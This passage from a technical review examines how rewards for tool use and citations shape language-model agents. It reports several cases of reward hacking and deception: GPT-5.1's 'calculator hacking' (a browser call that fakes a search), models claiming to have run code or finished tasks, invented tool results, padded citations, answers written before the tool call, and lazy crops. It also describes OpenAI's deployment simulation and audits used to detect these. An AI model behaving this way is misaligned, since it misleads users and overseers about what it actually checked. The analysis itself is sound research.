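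They say the program's weakness doesn't explain this, but their own figures suggest it was part of the reason. The program read text containing the false value, yet on average it rated the claims from memory as better supported. A careful reader would have noticed that the text contradicted those claims. Their broader argument still holds for unedited passages. When memory and passage agree, the passage fully supports a claim from memory, so no check of support can show where the claim came from. The same is true of the answer-support reward in Proof-of-Use, although it uses a different checker.

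A reader can check a claim against any source that supports it, even one the model found after settling on the answer. But if the developer added search to keep answers current, a model that answers from memory and then looks for sources that agree will fail when the facts have changed.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that only examining a model's internal workings can establish that it used a source, because it could write identical text without using it. That is true of a single output, but changing the source and asking again gives more information. This test shows what the model does with the changed source, and only indirectly what it did with the original.

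In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes citations less faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents trained from it, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, giving all four the same five passages per question. They then copied four words from the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger when naming the actor who played the Joker. After they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead.

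On Natural Questions, citations moved in this way for 14.0% of the untrained model's claims and for between 12.8% and 14.7% of the agents' claims. Across the four question sets, none of the agents was clearly better than the untrained model, and R-Search was somewhat worse. The study could have detected a difference of about seven points, so training for right answers probably did not make citation much better or worse. The agents could not run their own searches in this test, so the results don't rule out that agents make searches they don't use. The planted words also give the second passage some support for the claim, so a moved citation is weaker evidence than it looks.

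Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding only correct answers does not make citations more faithful. But R-Search also rewarded the model for copying out evidence that another model could use to answer the question. Its result suggests that rewarding usable evidence may not produce faithful citations either.

### Rewards for citations and how models inflate them

The simplest citation reward counts citations, so a model can game it by adding more. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a scoring model only on surface features of citations, without data on whether the sources existed. It gave higher scores to the output of fine-tuned or preference-trained models 86% of the time, mostly because that output had more citations. Asking for citations also raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in these models than in base models. Obedience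 to the request could explain this, and Naboulsi did not vary the training reward, so his answer to the question in his title is "possibly, but not proven."

Checking identifiers against a log, as Proof-of-Use does, catches invented sources but not real ones cited as padding. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, rewards the share of cited identifiers that exist, so citing one real source earns the same as citing twenty. Its reward therefore also includes a language model's ratings of whether each claim has the support it needs and whether the cited text is relevant. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages a model from citing the same few sources repeatedly, though it can still add citations up to the limit.

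*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) requires the citations to form a chain. For each difficult question, a language model first lists the separate facts that must be true of the answer. The agent gets credit for a fact if it names the people or things involved, its cited pages support the fact, and the fact connects to the final answer through other supported facts. The software reads at most 20 cited pages, so that the agent can't raise its score by citing everything it found.

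The last condition, the connection to the answer, mattered a lot. Without it, agents learned to find people or things that satisfied one fact on the list but had nothing to do with the answer. For example, if a question asked for a novelist who was born in a port city and won a certain prize, the agent could earn credit for finding any well-documented winner of the prize.

Zhang and colleagues pay this credit only when the final answer is right:

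R = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × evidence score

The evidence score is relative to the best in the group. A right answer with the best evidence earns 1, a right answer with half as much evidence earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns 0. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with several versions of this reward and tested for accuracy on four sets of hard search questions.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
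|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Evidence credit for right answers | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Same, without the connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Evidence credit for all answers | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Rewarding evidence regardless of whether the answer was right did worse on all four sets than not rewarding it at all. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to groups with few right answers, in which some wrong rollouts get a positive advantage for their citations. Proof-of-Use also rewards citations in wrong answers, but it still improved on its baseline. Its training questions were probably much easier, so groups with few right answers would have been rarer.

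*OpenReward* (2025) found the same pattern when training models that search for evidence before judging long answers. Rewarding tool use only when the judgement was correct worked, while rewarding it regardless led to excessive searching and rewarding only the judgement led to too little. The chain method applies more narrowly, however, because it needs questions that break down into a known list of facts. Developers can generate that list automatically for short-answer puzzles, but not for most of the open-ended questions people ask a research agent.

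## Surface bonuses that reached deployed models

The search agents in these studies were research models, so few people relied on their answers. But OpenAI found a related behavior in a publicly deployed model. GPT-5.1 Thinking, released in November 2025, used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking.

### What GPT-5.1 did

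*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, defines calculator hacking but gives no sample conversation. In an invented example, a user asks which of two phone plans is cheaper over two years. The model recalls a monthly price for each plan, uses the browser tool to multiply both by 24, and answers as if it had looked the prices up. The multiplication is right, but the prices may be years out of date.

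OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". Both descriptions suggest that training rewarded use of the web tool without checking what the model used it for. If the check counts any browser call, the model can pass it with a multiplication, which returns no pages to read or cite. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a document about the model's safety tests, OpenAI labels the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", so a citation requirement may also have contributed. None of these publications specifies the reward terms, their sizes or the check.

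OpenAI shows GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking only in a chart, but calls it the highest rate of misaligned behaviour in that comparison. The comparison also includes GPT-5.4, which presented information as true contrary to its own reasoning in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so GPT-5.1's rate was presumably above one response in 310. The rate fell to 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2, or about one in 9,100. OpenAI doesn't say what it changed between the two models. Calculator hacking then rose to 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4, more than three times the rate in GPT-5.2.

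OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a broader measure, deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. Reward hacking counts as one kind. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the deception rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Calculator hacking may explain much of the drop, but the card doesn't break the total down.

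### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues studied the behaviour with a method they call deployment simulation. To simulate the release of GPT-5.1, they started with conversations that users had held with its predecessor, GPT-5. The procedure has five steps:

1. Software removes identifying information, picks a user message at random, and deletes everything after it.
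2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to normal use as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model with fixed grading instructions labels each reply, which gives a forecast rate for each kind.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations, so that the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

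OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those.

An ordinary safety test would catch calculator hacking only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Replaying conversations avoids this problem because everyday questions can prompt misbehaviour that developers didn't expect. The old conversations don't need to contain the behaviour themselves. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, before GPT-5.1 existed. In these replays, the model's rate of calculator hacking was similar to its rate in real use. This is encouraging for researchers outside OpenAI, but forecasts from WildChat were much worse on average for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with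 tools and long tasks, which include calculator hacking.

However, OpenAI ran the audit only after release, when users had already encountered calculator hacking. It says the audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release. Because the researchers already knew what to look for and the behaviour was fairly common, Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, which would rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

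Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how much the method can miss. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses for calculator hacking and three kinds of false claim about the model's own work.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
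| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, predicting that the rate would triple. The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of all 20 categories. It predicted that the rate would fall to almost nothing, but the true rate was 21 times higher than forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, and suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies. They say they have since fixed that problem.

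Tools make realistic simulation harder, because the result of a search or a file edit depends on things outside the conversation. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator was also given information such as the original run, the code files and past tool replies, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI replayed conversations again before releasing GPT-5.5.

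### Why a false search is worse than a wasted call

A useless tool call wastes a little time and computing power. Calculator hacking also misleads the user, who takes the visible search as evidence that the model checked its answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a proper search, so a careful user double-checks only the answers that didn't involve a search. Out of 100 answers with a fake search, 20 will be wrong, and the user will check none of them. If the model had openly answered from memory, the user would have had a chance to catch all 20.

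Calculator hacking can mislead developers in the same way. GPT-5.1 did call the browser, so the behavior looks like diligent research in a log that records only which tool the model called. The check has to count only the browser's search calls, though even that wouldn't prevent tool-call hacking.

### Claims about steps that never happened

A model can also claim to have done a step without making any tool call. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. The released version can run Python, according to OpenAI's system card, so the test didn't match the conditions under which most people used the model. Anyone checking the log would immediately see that the model had made no call.

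Nobody has established why o3 did this. It may have learned to describe using tools when it was trained with them, and kept doing so when they were missing. A reward for right answers alone could have left such false claims uncorrected. o3 could also have been imitating the many people online who describe code they have run. A bonus for using tools is another possible cause, but the false claim isn't evidence that there was one.

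In OpenAI's tests, later models still made false claims when a step failed. In one test, the questions required web browsing, but every call to the browser returned an error. GPT-5.1 Thinking gave a deceptive reply in 9.4% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 9.1%, a much smaller improvement than in ordinary traffic.

Another test used questions about images that OpenAI had removed. The test had a strict version, with instructions such as "Only output an integer", and a lenient one.

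| Deceptive replies about a missing image | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |

A model that may output only an integer can't say that the image is missing without breaking the format. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction, which fits the 35-point gap between the two versions. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 in the lenient version, so the format is only part of the cause. The result suggests that when a format reward is used as a gate, the format should include an accepted way to report that a step failed. Otherwise, a model might earn reward for an invented answer in the right layout but would get none for honestly reporting the failure.

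### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless case, in which the company did trace a habit to a particular reward. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. During training, a separate reward encouraged this style, and it turned out to favour metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The reward was a style bonus, since it depended on how the text read and required no search, calculation or other step.

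The first sign came after the release of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of these creatures became much more common.

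OpenAI then found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one. Some of this difference could come from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were, how the reward was calculated, or how heavily it counted against other rewards.

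More surprisingly, the creatures also became more common during training in responses without the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only when those instructions were present. The proportional increase was nearly the same, but the increase in number could still be much smaller there. If goblins appeared in 100 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and one of every 10,000 others, doubling both rates would add 100 per 10,000 in the first group and one per 10,000 in the second.

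The habit could plausibly have spread in two ways. A model uses the same weights for every personality, so an update that makes a word more probable under one set of instructions can make it more probable under others. The habit could also have spread through training data. Developers often train a model further on its own rollouts, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. A habit that a reward created in one model can therefore reach the next model even if the developer has removed the reward.

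OpenAI's evidence for this account is good but indirect. OpenAI doesn't report a run with only the Nerdy reward removed, which would show how much of the habit the reward caused. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it was released without a Nerdy personality. The examples may have spread the habit to GPT-5.5, but the reward may also have acted on it directly, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause.

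OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. The filter needed some care because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding agent, to avoid mentioning the creatures. Such an instruction can suppress a habit without removing it from the model.

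The same thing could happen with a procedure bonus. A developer who rewards searching only on questions about current events, to avoid needless searches elsewhere, might still get a model that searches more on everything. The goblin case doesn't show that this will happen, since a favourite word carries over to other prompts much more easily than a sequence of tool calls. But it does show that limiting a bonus to certain prompts isn't enough to contain its effect, so the developer should measure the behaviour on prompts where the bonus never applied.

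Developers also have to know what to measure. Williams and colleagues audited conversations from the same series of models, during the months when the models were mentioning goblins more and more often, and reported calculator hacking as the only new problem. They were looking for misaligned behaviour, which doesn't include an occasional mention of a goblin.

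## Bonuses for calling image tools

Developers can often check a model's use of an image tool more closely than its use of web search, because they know which part of the picture contains the answer. Vision-language models take both pictures and text as input, and some can call tools that crop, enlarge, rotate or draw on a picture. If a user asks for the colour of a distant cyclist's helmet in a street photograph, the model can write the coordinates of a box around the cyclist. Software then cuts out that region, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation, and the model can crop again or answer.

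### Why models leave the tools unused

Models often neglect these tools when trained with an outcome reward alone. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "learning trap" and gives two causes. A model that has just learned to crop does it badly, so its early crops lead to more wrong answers than plain reasoning. Many training questions also don't need a crop, so the model can earn the full reward without one.

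For example, a model might be right 60% of the time when it answers at once, 40% when it crops clumsily, and 80% if it could crop well. Because answering at once is right more often than clumsy cropping, training makes cropping rarer, and the model never gets the practice it needs to reach 80%. The robot arm that held on to its brick got stuck for much the same reason. Su and colleagues saw tool use decline under an ordinary outcome reward even though they had first tuned their model on 7,500 example solutions.

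*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already zoom in on images, on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in space. The share of rollouts that used the zoom tool fell from about 20% to about 2%. Accuracy rose at the same time, so the model may not have needed the tool. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) points out that on the usual tests cropping often adds only 2% to 5% to accuracy, and reinforcement learning without tools can match this gain.

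### The conditional bonus and the curiosity bonus

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, found in early attempts that their model was reluctant to zoom in and often chose a poor region when it did. They added a conditional bonus:

R = accuracy reward + format reward + (tool bonus, if the answer is right)

The model gets the tool bonus if it zoomed in at least once and answered correctly. The correct-answer requirement is meant to discourage unnecessary calls.

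They also filtered the training questions, removing those that the untrained model always or never got right. Among the questions about fine detail, they kept only those the model could solve when given the correct region. This selection favours zooming even without a bonus, because a good crop then leads to more right answers. On V*, a test about small details in large photographs, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.1%.

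The bonus may have contributed little to that. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model without a tool bonus. Its model scored 93.0% and 89.5% on the two parts of V*, compared with 91.3% and 88.2% for DeepEyes. It was also trained on different questions and for more steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

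Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus pays for practice, whether or not the answer is right:

R = c + α × max(H − u, 0) × t + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here c is 1 for a right answer, t is 1 if the rollout uses an image tool, u is the share of rollouts for the same question that use one, and H is the share the developer wants. The last term is a penalty that begins when the number of calls, n, exceeds a limit, N. The weights α and β set the size of the two terms.

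With illustrative values of H = 0.3 and α = 0.5, if one rollout in eight uses a tool, that rollout gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or about 0.09. If three in eight do, the share is above the target and none of them gets a bonus. The bonus is therefore largest when the model almost never uses the tool, and it falls to zero once the share of rollouts that use it reaches H.

Under GRPO, the size of the bonus cancels out when every answer in a group is wrong, so the bonus is effectively on below the target and off above it rather than fading gradually. When Kim and colleagues added this bonus to their own training, tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps. The formula doesn't obviously explain this rise, since it gives no bonus for exceeding the target.

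### Answers written before the tool call

Dong and colleagues also tested a conditional bonus modelled on the one in DeepEyes and set it at 1, the same as the reward for a right answer. With that bonus the agent used tools more, but it often wrote its answer before calling the tool, and many calls were noisy or redundant, which they regard as reward hacking.

The formula makes the hack easy because it gives the bonus for a correct answer and a tool call in either order. Leaving the format reward aside, a model that can already answer correctly gets 1 for the answer alone and 2 if it then crops something. The evidence is a comparison of sample rollouts, with no figure for how often this happened. Requiring the call to come first would prevent calls after the answer, but the model could still work out the answer, make a call it doesn't need and then write the answer.

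Their alternative, ToolsRL, has two stages, like R1-Searcher. The first stage rewards accurate tool use and leaves out the original question. The model must find a named object, turn a document upright, or draw a line through a point on a chart, and the software compares the result with a known solution. For rotation, the model earns 1 if the image ends up upright. For drawing, it earns partial credit that falls with distance from the correct place. An all-or-nothing version, which required the mark to be within 10 pixels, gave so little feedback that the model rarely tried the point-marking tool.

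For a crop, let T be the area of the target inside it, M the area of the target it misses, and E the extra area it includes. The score is

2T / (2T + 0.1E + M)

The score penalizes missing part of the target ten times as heavily as including the same area of background. If the target covers 100 pixels and the crop contains all of it plus 900 others, the score is 200/290, or 0.69. With equal weights it would be 0.18. A score of 0.5 appears to be enough for full credit, so a model could get full credit by "zooming in" on the whole image whenever the target covers at least a twenty-first of it.

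The model must also pick which of its images shows the right result. Half of the first-stage tool reward depends on the best image in the rollout and half on the image the model picked. When Dong and colleagues used only the best-image half, the model made many redundant calls, and with only the picked-image half it made few.

The second stage drops the tool rewards and scores the model on correct answers and correct format. The model still made about three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one for a model trained only on answers. The table shows some of the test scores, and its last column is a simple average over all eleven tests. VisualProbe is another test of searching large images.

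| Training reward | Rotated documents (DocVQA) | V*, spatial questions | VisualProbe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 50.2 | 73.6 | 28.4 | 55.9 |
| Right answers | 62.6 | 89.5 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Right answers and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
| Right answers and tool accuracy together | 58.1 | 89.5 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| ToolsRL, in two stages | 77.3 | 89.4 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

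The conditional bonus helped with rotated documents but lowered scores on spatial questions by about nine points, and on average it was slightly worse than no bonus. Rewarding tool accuracy and answers together was even worse, because the model often reverted to reasoning in text.

ToolsRL gained most over the answer reward on documents from a collection it had trained on, rotated the same way. It gained only 1.4 points on rotated infographics from another collection. The two-stage runs may also have had more training, at 200 steps per stage. But the two runs with half of the first-stage reward averaged 64.0 and 64.1, so extra steps alone probably don't explain the result.

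When the first stage's training set included upright documents, the model learned the shortcut of picking the original image as the correct one without trying any rotations. Leaving those documents out raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and cut the average number of calls from 7.0 to 4.3, but it also meant that the model never practised leaving an upright document alone in this stage.

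### Rewarding a prescribed sequence of tools

Guo and colleagues list the tools each training question requires. They can do this because they create the problems themselves by rotating or flipping a picture and then asking about something small in it. Their model, CodeVision, writes code to manipulate the image, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of tools.

If a question requires N tools, each is worth up to 1/N. The model earns the full 1/N the first time it makes the correct rotation or flip. For a crop, the reward depends on the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A crop earns a reward only if it improves on the best one so far. The model gets another bonus if it uses exactly the required tools in the prescribed order, with no wrong or redundant steps.

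Suppose a picture needs a rotation and then a crop, so that each is worth up to 0.5. The model rotates correctly and earns 0.5. It then makes four crops:

| Crop | Overlap | Best so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The crops earn 0.30 in total, which is half of the best overlap. If each crop earned credit for its own overlap, the total would be 0.85, and the model could collect more by repeating a good crop. The improvements add up to the final best overlap, much as the terms of a potential-based bonus cancel. But the model keeps this reward at the end of the rollout, so the bonus can still change which policy is optimal.

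The rule limits the total reward but doesn't make the model stop. Guo and colleagues saw the agent go on cropping for tiny improvements long after it had found the answer. It also tried to rotate pictures that were already upright, and it ran through rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn because one of them was likely to earn the reward. In one case the agent made the correct rotation first, kept rotating, spoiled the image and got the answer wrong. They added three penalties, each worth 0.5:

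- The rollout has more tool-call turns than the number of required tools plus one.
- The answer is right, but the crop's overlap with the correct region is below 0.1.
- The model rotates or flips a picture that needs no tools.

In the example above, the four crops and the rotation take five turns, two more than the limit, so the penalty exceeds the total reward for the crops. The penalty is less effective at discouraging a model from trying every rotation. If one rotation is required, a model that tries all three earns 1 for the correct one and loses 0.5, which is still better than never rotating. The penalty is also a fixed amount, so once a model exceeds the limit, further turns don't increase it.

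The second penalty can punish a harmless crop. A box that contains the whole target but has eleven times its area gets an overlap score of only 0.09, so a correct answer loses half its reward. ToolsRL would score the same crop at 0.67. The more generous score suits a tool meant to make something readable, since a slightly loose crop can do that as well as a tight one.

Removing the penalties lowered accuracy on V* from 83.7% to 71.2%, below the untrained model's 74.6%. On Guo and colleagues' test, which combines tiny text with rotated or flipped pictures, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 55.9%. Removing the tool rewards instead lowered accuracy to 78.5% on V* and 50.7% on Guo and colleagues' test. The penalties therefore mattered more on V*, which tests cropping, while the rewards mattered more when the task needed several tools.

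### Whether the bonus should depend on the answer

The search experiments of Zhang and colleagues and *OpenReward* provide the best support for a conditional bonus, because rewarding evidence or tool use regardless of the result backfired there.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite design in *FaithEyes*. Their tool reward is 0.2 times the share of calls that run without error and return a helpful image. If a rollout makes four calls, and one crashes and another returns an irrelevant crop, the reward is 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.1. The model itself judges whether each image helps, in a separate role where it sees only the question and the image.

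One version of the model received the tool-use reward only when its answer was right, and another received it whether or not the answer was right. In the first version, the share of failed calls twice rose sharply, reaching about 18%. Tool calls then fell towards zero and never recovered. In the second version, failures stayed low and the model kept using tools.

They trace the failures to questions the model cannot yet solve. Suppose all eight rollouts give a wrong answer, but four contain helpful crops and four contain code that crashes. A conditional bonus gives every rollout 0, so training does not discourage the broken code. An independent bonus gives the rollouts with working crops 0.2, so training favours them over the ones that crash.

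This explains the broken code better than the disappearance of the calls. The calls probably also disappeared because a conditional bonus is worth less as questions get harder, since its expected value is the bonus multiplied by the model's chance of being right. The next table uses a bonus of 0.2 and assumes that using a tool initially lowers accuracy by two points and that every call is helpful.

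| Question | Answer directly | Use a tool, conditional bonus | Use a tool, independent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (10% right directly, 8% with a tool) | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.28 |
| Easy (80% right directly, 78% with a tool) | 0.80 | 0.936 | 0.98 |

On the hard question, the conditional bonus is too small to make up for the lost accuracy, so training discourages tool use. It encourages tool use on the easy question, where the tool is least needed. The independent bonus keeps the tool in use on both questions, but like other independent bonuses, it also rewards wrong answers.

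This could also explain why Kim and colleagues saw the opposite result. Under their conditional bonus, tool use rose from about 20% to 100%. Their model answered multiple-choice questions and got more than half right before training, so it already had many right answers that could earn the bonus. It also only had to write the coordinates of a box, whereas the FaithEyes model had to write working code. Wang and colleagues removed the questions their model always got right, which made a conditional bonus harder to earn. Neither study tested these differences directly.

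The FaithEyes experiment compared two versions of a reward for helpful calls, without a flat bonus like the one in DeepEyes, and gave no accuracy figures for the conditional version. It therefore doesn't show that conditional bonuses generally make models stop using tools. Wang and colleagues also measured DeepEyes, which still averaged one call per question.

Developers can avoid choosing between the two by changing the reward during training. ToolsRL rewards accurate tool use before the model has to answer any questions, then removes that reward. The model gets feedback on its tool use even when it can't solve the question, and it gains nothing from adding useless calls later. This method requires questions with known correct crops or rotations, which developers can produce more easily for altered documents than for ordinary photographs.

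### Whether more tool calls improve accuracy

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, how often a model used tools had little relation to its accuracy. They tested on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions about height, location and orientation. Some of their runs also used entropy regularisation, an extra term that keeps the model's word choices varied so that it explores more, and that switches off when they are varied enough.

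| Training | Rollouts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 2% | 59.2% |
| Right answers only, tool forbidden | 0% | 58.1% |
| Conditional tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularisation | 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularisation, tool forbidden | 0% | 57.8% |

Raising tool use from 2% to 100% added 0.7 points. That gain is doubtful, because the language model that read the answers disagreed with human checkers on 4.4% of a sample. On a separate test of depth perception, the model trained with the conditional bonus scored 74.5%. The model scored 76.7% when rewarded only for right answers, and 77.6% before training.

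The extra crops also showed the model little new. At step 40, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question, but its crops for the same question overlapped as much as before. Entropy regularisation spread the crops out more. One question asked whether a man was facing a dressing room or a baby. The ordinary model kept cropping the man, while the model with varied rollouts also cropped the stroller.

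Kim and colleagues interpret the tool as scaffolding, meaning that it helps the model learn even if the model later stops using it. Entropy regularisation gave no improvement in runs where the tool was forbidden, which supports this interpretation. Using entropy regularisation for only the first 60 steps still gave 62.5%. The 62.9% is the best score during training, so it may be slightly inflated, but the three main methods ranked in the same order on a set of medical images with different tools.

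These results apply to questions that a model can often answer from the whole picture. When text is upside down or too small to read, a tool can supply information the model doesn't have, and ToolsRL's gains on such tasks came with more calls. But even on these tasks, the number of calls is a poor guide to accuracy. On three tests with small details, FaithEyes averaged about 0.9 calls per question and was more accurate than CodeV, which made between 1.3 and 3.2.

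A right answer after a tool call doesn't show that the call helped, either. When Wang and colleagues stopped scaling the tool reward by helpfulness, average accuracy on the three tests fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%. But among rollouts that used a tool on the test with the largest images, the share of right answers with at least one helpful crop fell from 53.1% to 9.8%.

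## Paying for tool calls that change the answer

A bonus for making a tool call rewards a useless image crop as much as a useful one, even if the bonus is given only when the final answer is right. The rewards for two image agents, CodeV and TACO, are designed to reflect what a call contributes. CodeV is rewarded for crops that show what the question asks about, and TACO is rewarded when its answer was wrong before the call and right after it.

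### How many right answers had a relevant crop

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) first audited existing agents on V*, the test about small details in large photographs. They showed GPT-4o the question and each crop the agent had made, and asked whether the crop clearly showed anything the question mentioned. If at least one crop did, they called the tool use faithful. Tool use was faithful in 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's. The researchers suggest that the agents often guessed from cues such as the answer options. The agents also see the whole photograph from the start, so some may have found the answer there.

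The next table includes their own agent and two harder tests with 4K and 8K images. Each cell gives the share of all questions answered correctly, then the share answered correctly with a faithful crop.

| Agent | V* | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8 / 49.7 | 73.1 / 24.7 | 69.1 / 6.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6 / 34.1 | 70.1 / 20.1 | 68.5 / 7.6 |
| Thyme | 82.7 / 7.0 | 76.8 / 1.0 | 71.2 / 1.2 |
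| CodeV | 84.8 / 68.0 | 76.1 / 33.5 | 71.3 / 13.3 |

Thyme called a visual tool in fewer than 10% of its rollouts and often wrote about a "cropped image" it had never made. CodeV did best on all three tests, but on the 8K images about four in five of its correct answers came without a relevant crop.

The audit's standard is also lenient. One sample question asks whether a mailbox is to the left or right of a woman, and the agent's first crop shows only her face and a wall. The crop isn't enough to answer the question, but it should pass under the prompt's wording because it shows the woman, whom the question mentions. Yet Hou and colleagues present this rollout as unfaithful.

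### Judging the crop

CodeV writes code to crop and edit images. After training it on example solutions, Hou and colleagues used this reward for reinforcement learning:

R = λ_acc × answer reward + λ_tool × tool reward

The tool reward is the average score of the rollout's code steps. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger vision-language model, scores the crops. It is given the question and the crop but not the agent's reasoning or code, because early experiments had shown that judging those was expensive and unreliable. Comparing each crop with a known correct region, as ToolsRL and CodeVision do, would have required marked regions for every training image.

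The judge's printed instructions give 1 for a crop that clearly contains at least one object from the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Hou and colleagues keep λ_tool below λ_acc but don't give the values. With illustrative weights of 0.5 and 1, and counting the tool reward as zero when there is no call, the totals are:

| Rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, relevant crop | 1.5 |
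| Right answer, irrelevant crop | 1.125 |
| Right answer, no crop | 1 |
| Wrong answer, relevant crop | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer, no crop | 0 |

Because λ_tool is limited, a wrong answer with a perfect crop always earns less than a right answer without one. Averaging also stops the model from collecting reward by repeating crops, since a poor second crop lowers the average. As written, the training formula leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a small tool reward stays small. But an irrelevant crop still earns a little more than no crop, which is odd for a reward meant to discourage decorative calls.

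A model can also try to satisfy the judge with a "lazy crop", a box so large that it is bound to contain the target but hardly enlarges it. In another rollout that Hou and colleagues label unfaithful, the agent cropped too tightly around a person and then tried again with a box covering 73% of the photograph. To discourage lazy crops, they include few large boxes in the example solutions, so the model tends to crop closely from the start. They also say the judge marks down crops in which the target is small or hard to see. But the judge's printed instructions don't mention crop size, so the penalty depends on how the judge interprets "clearly contains".

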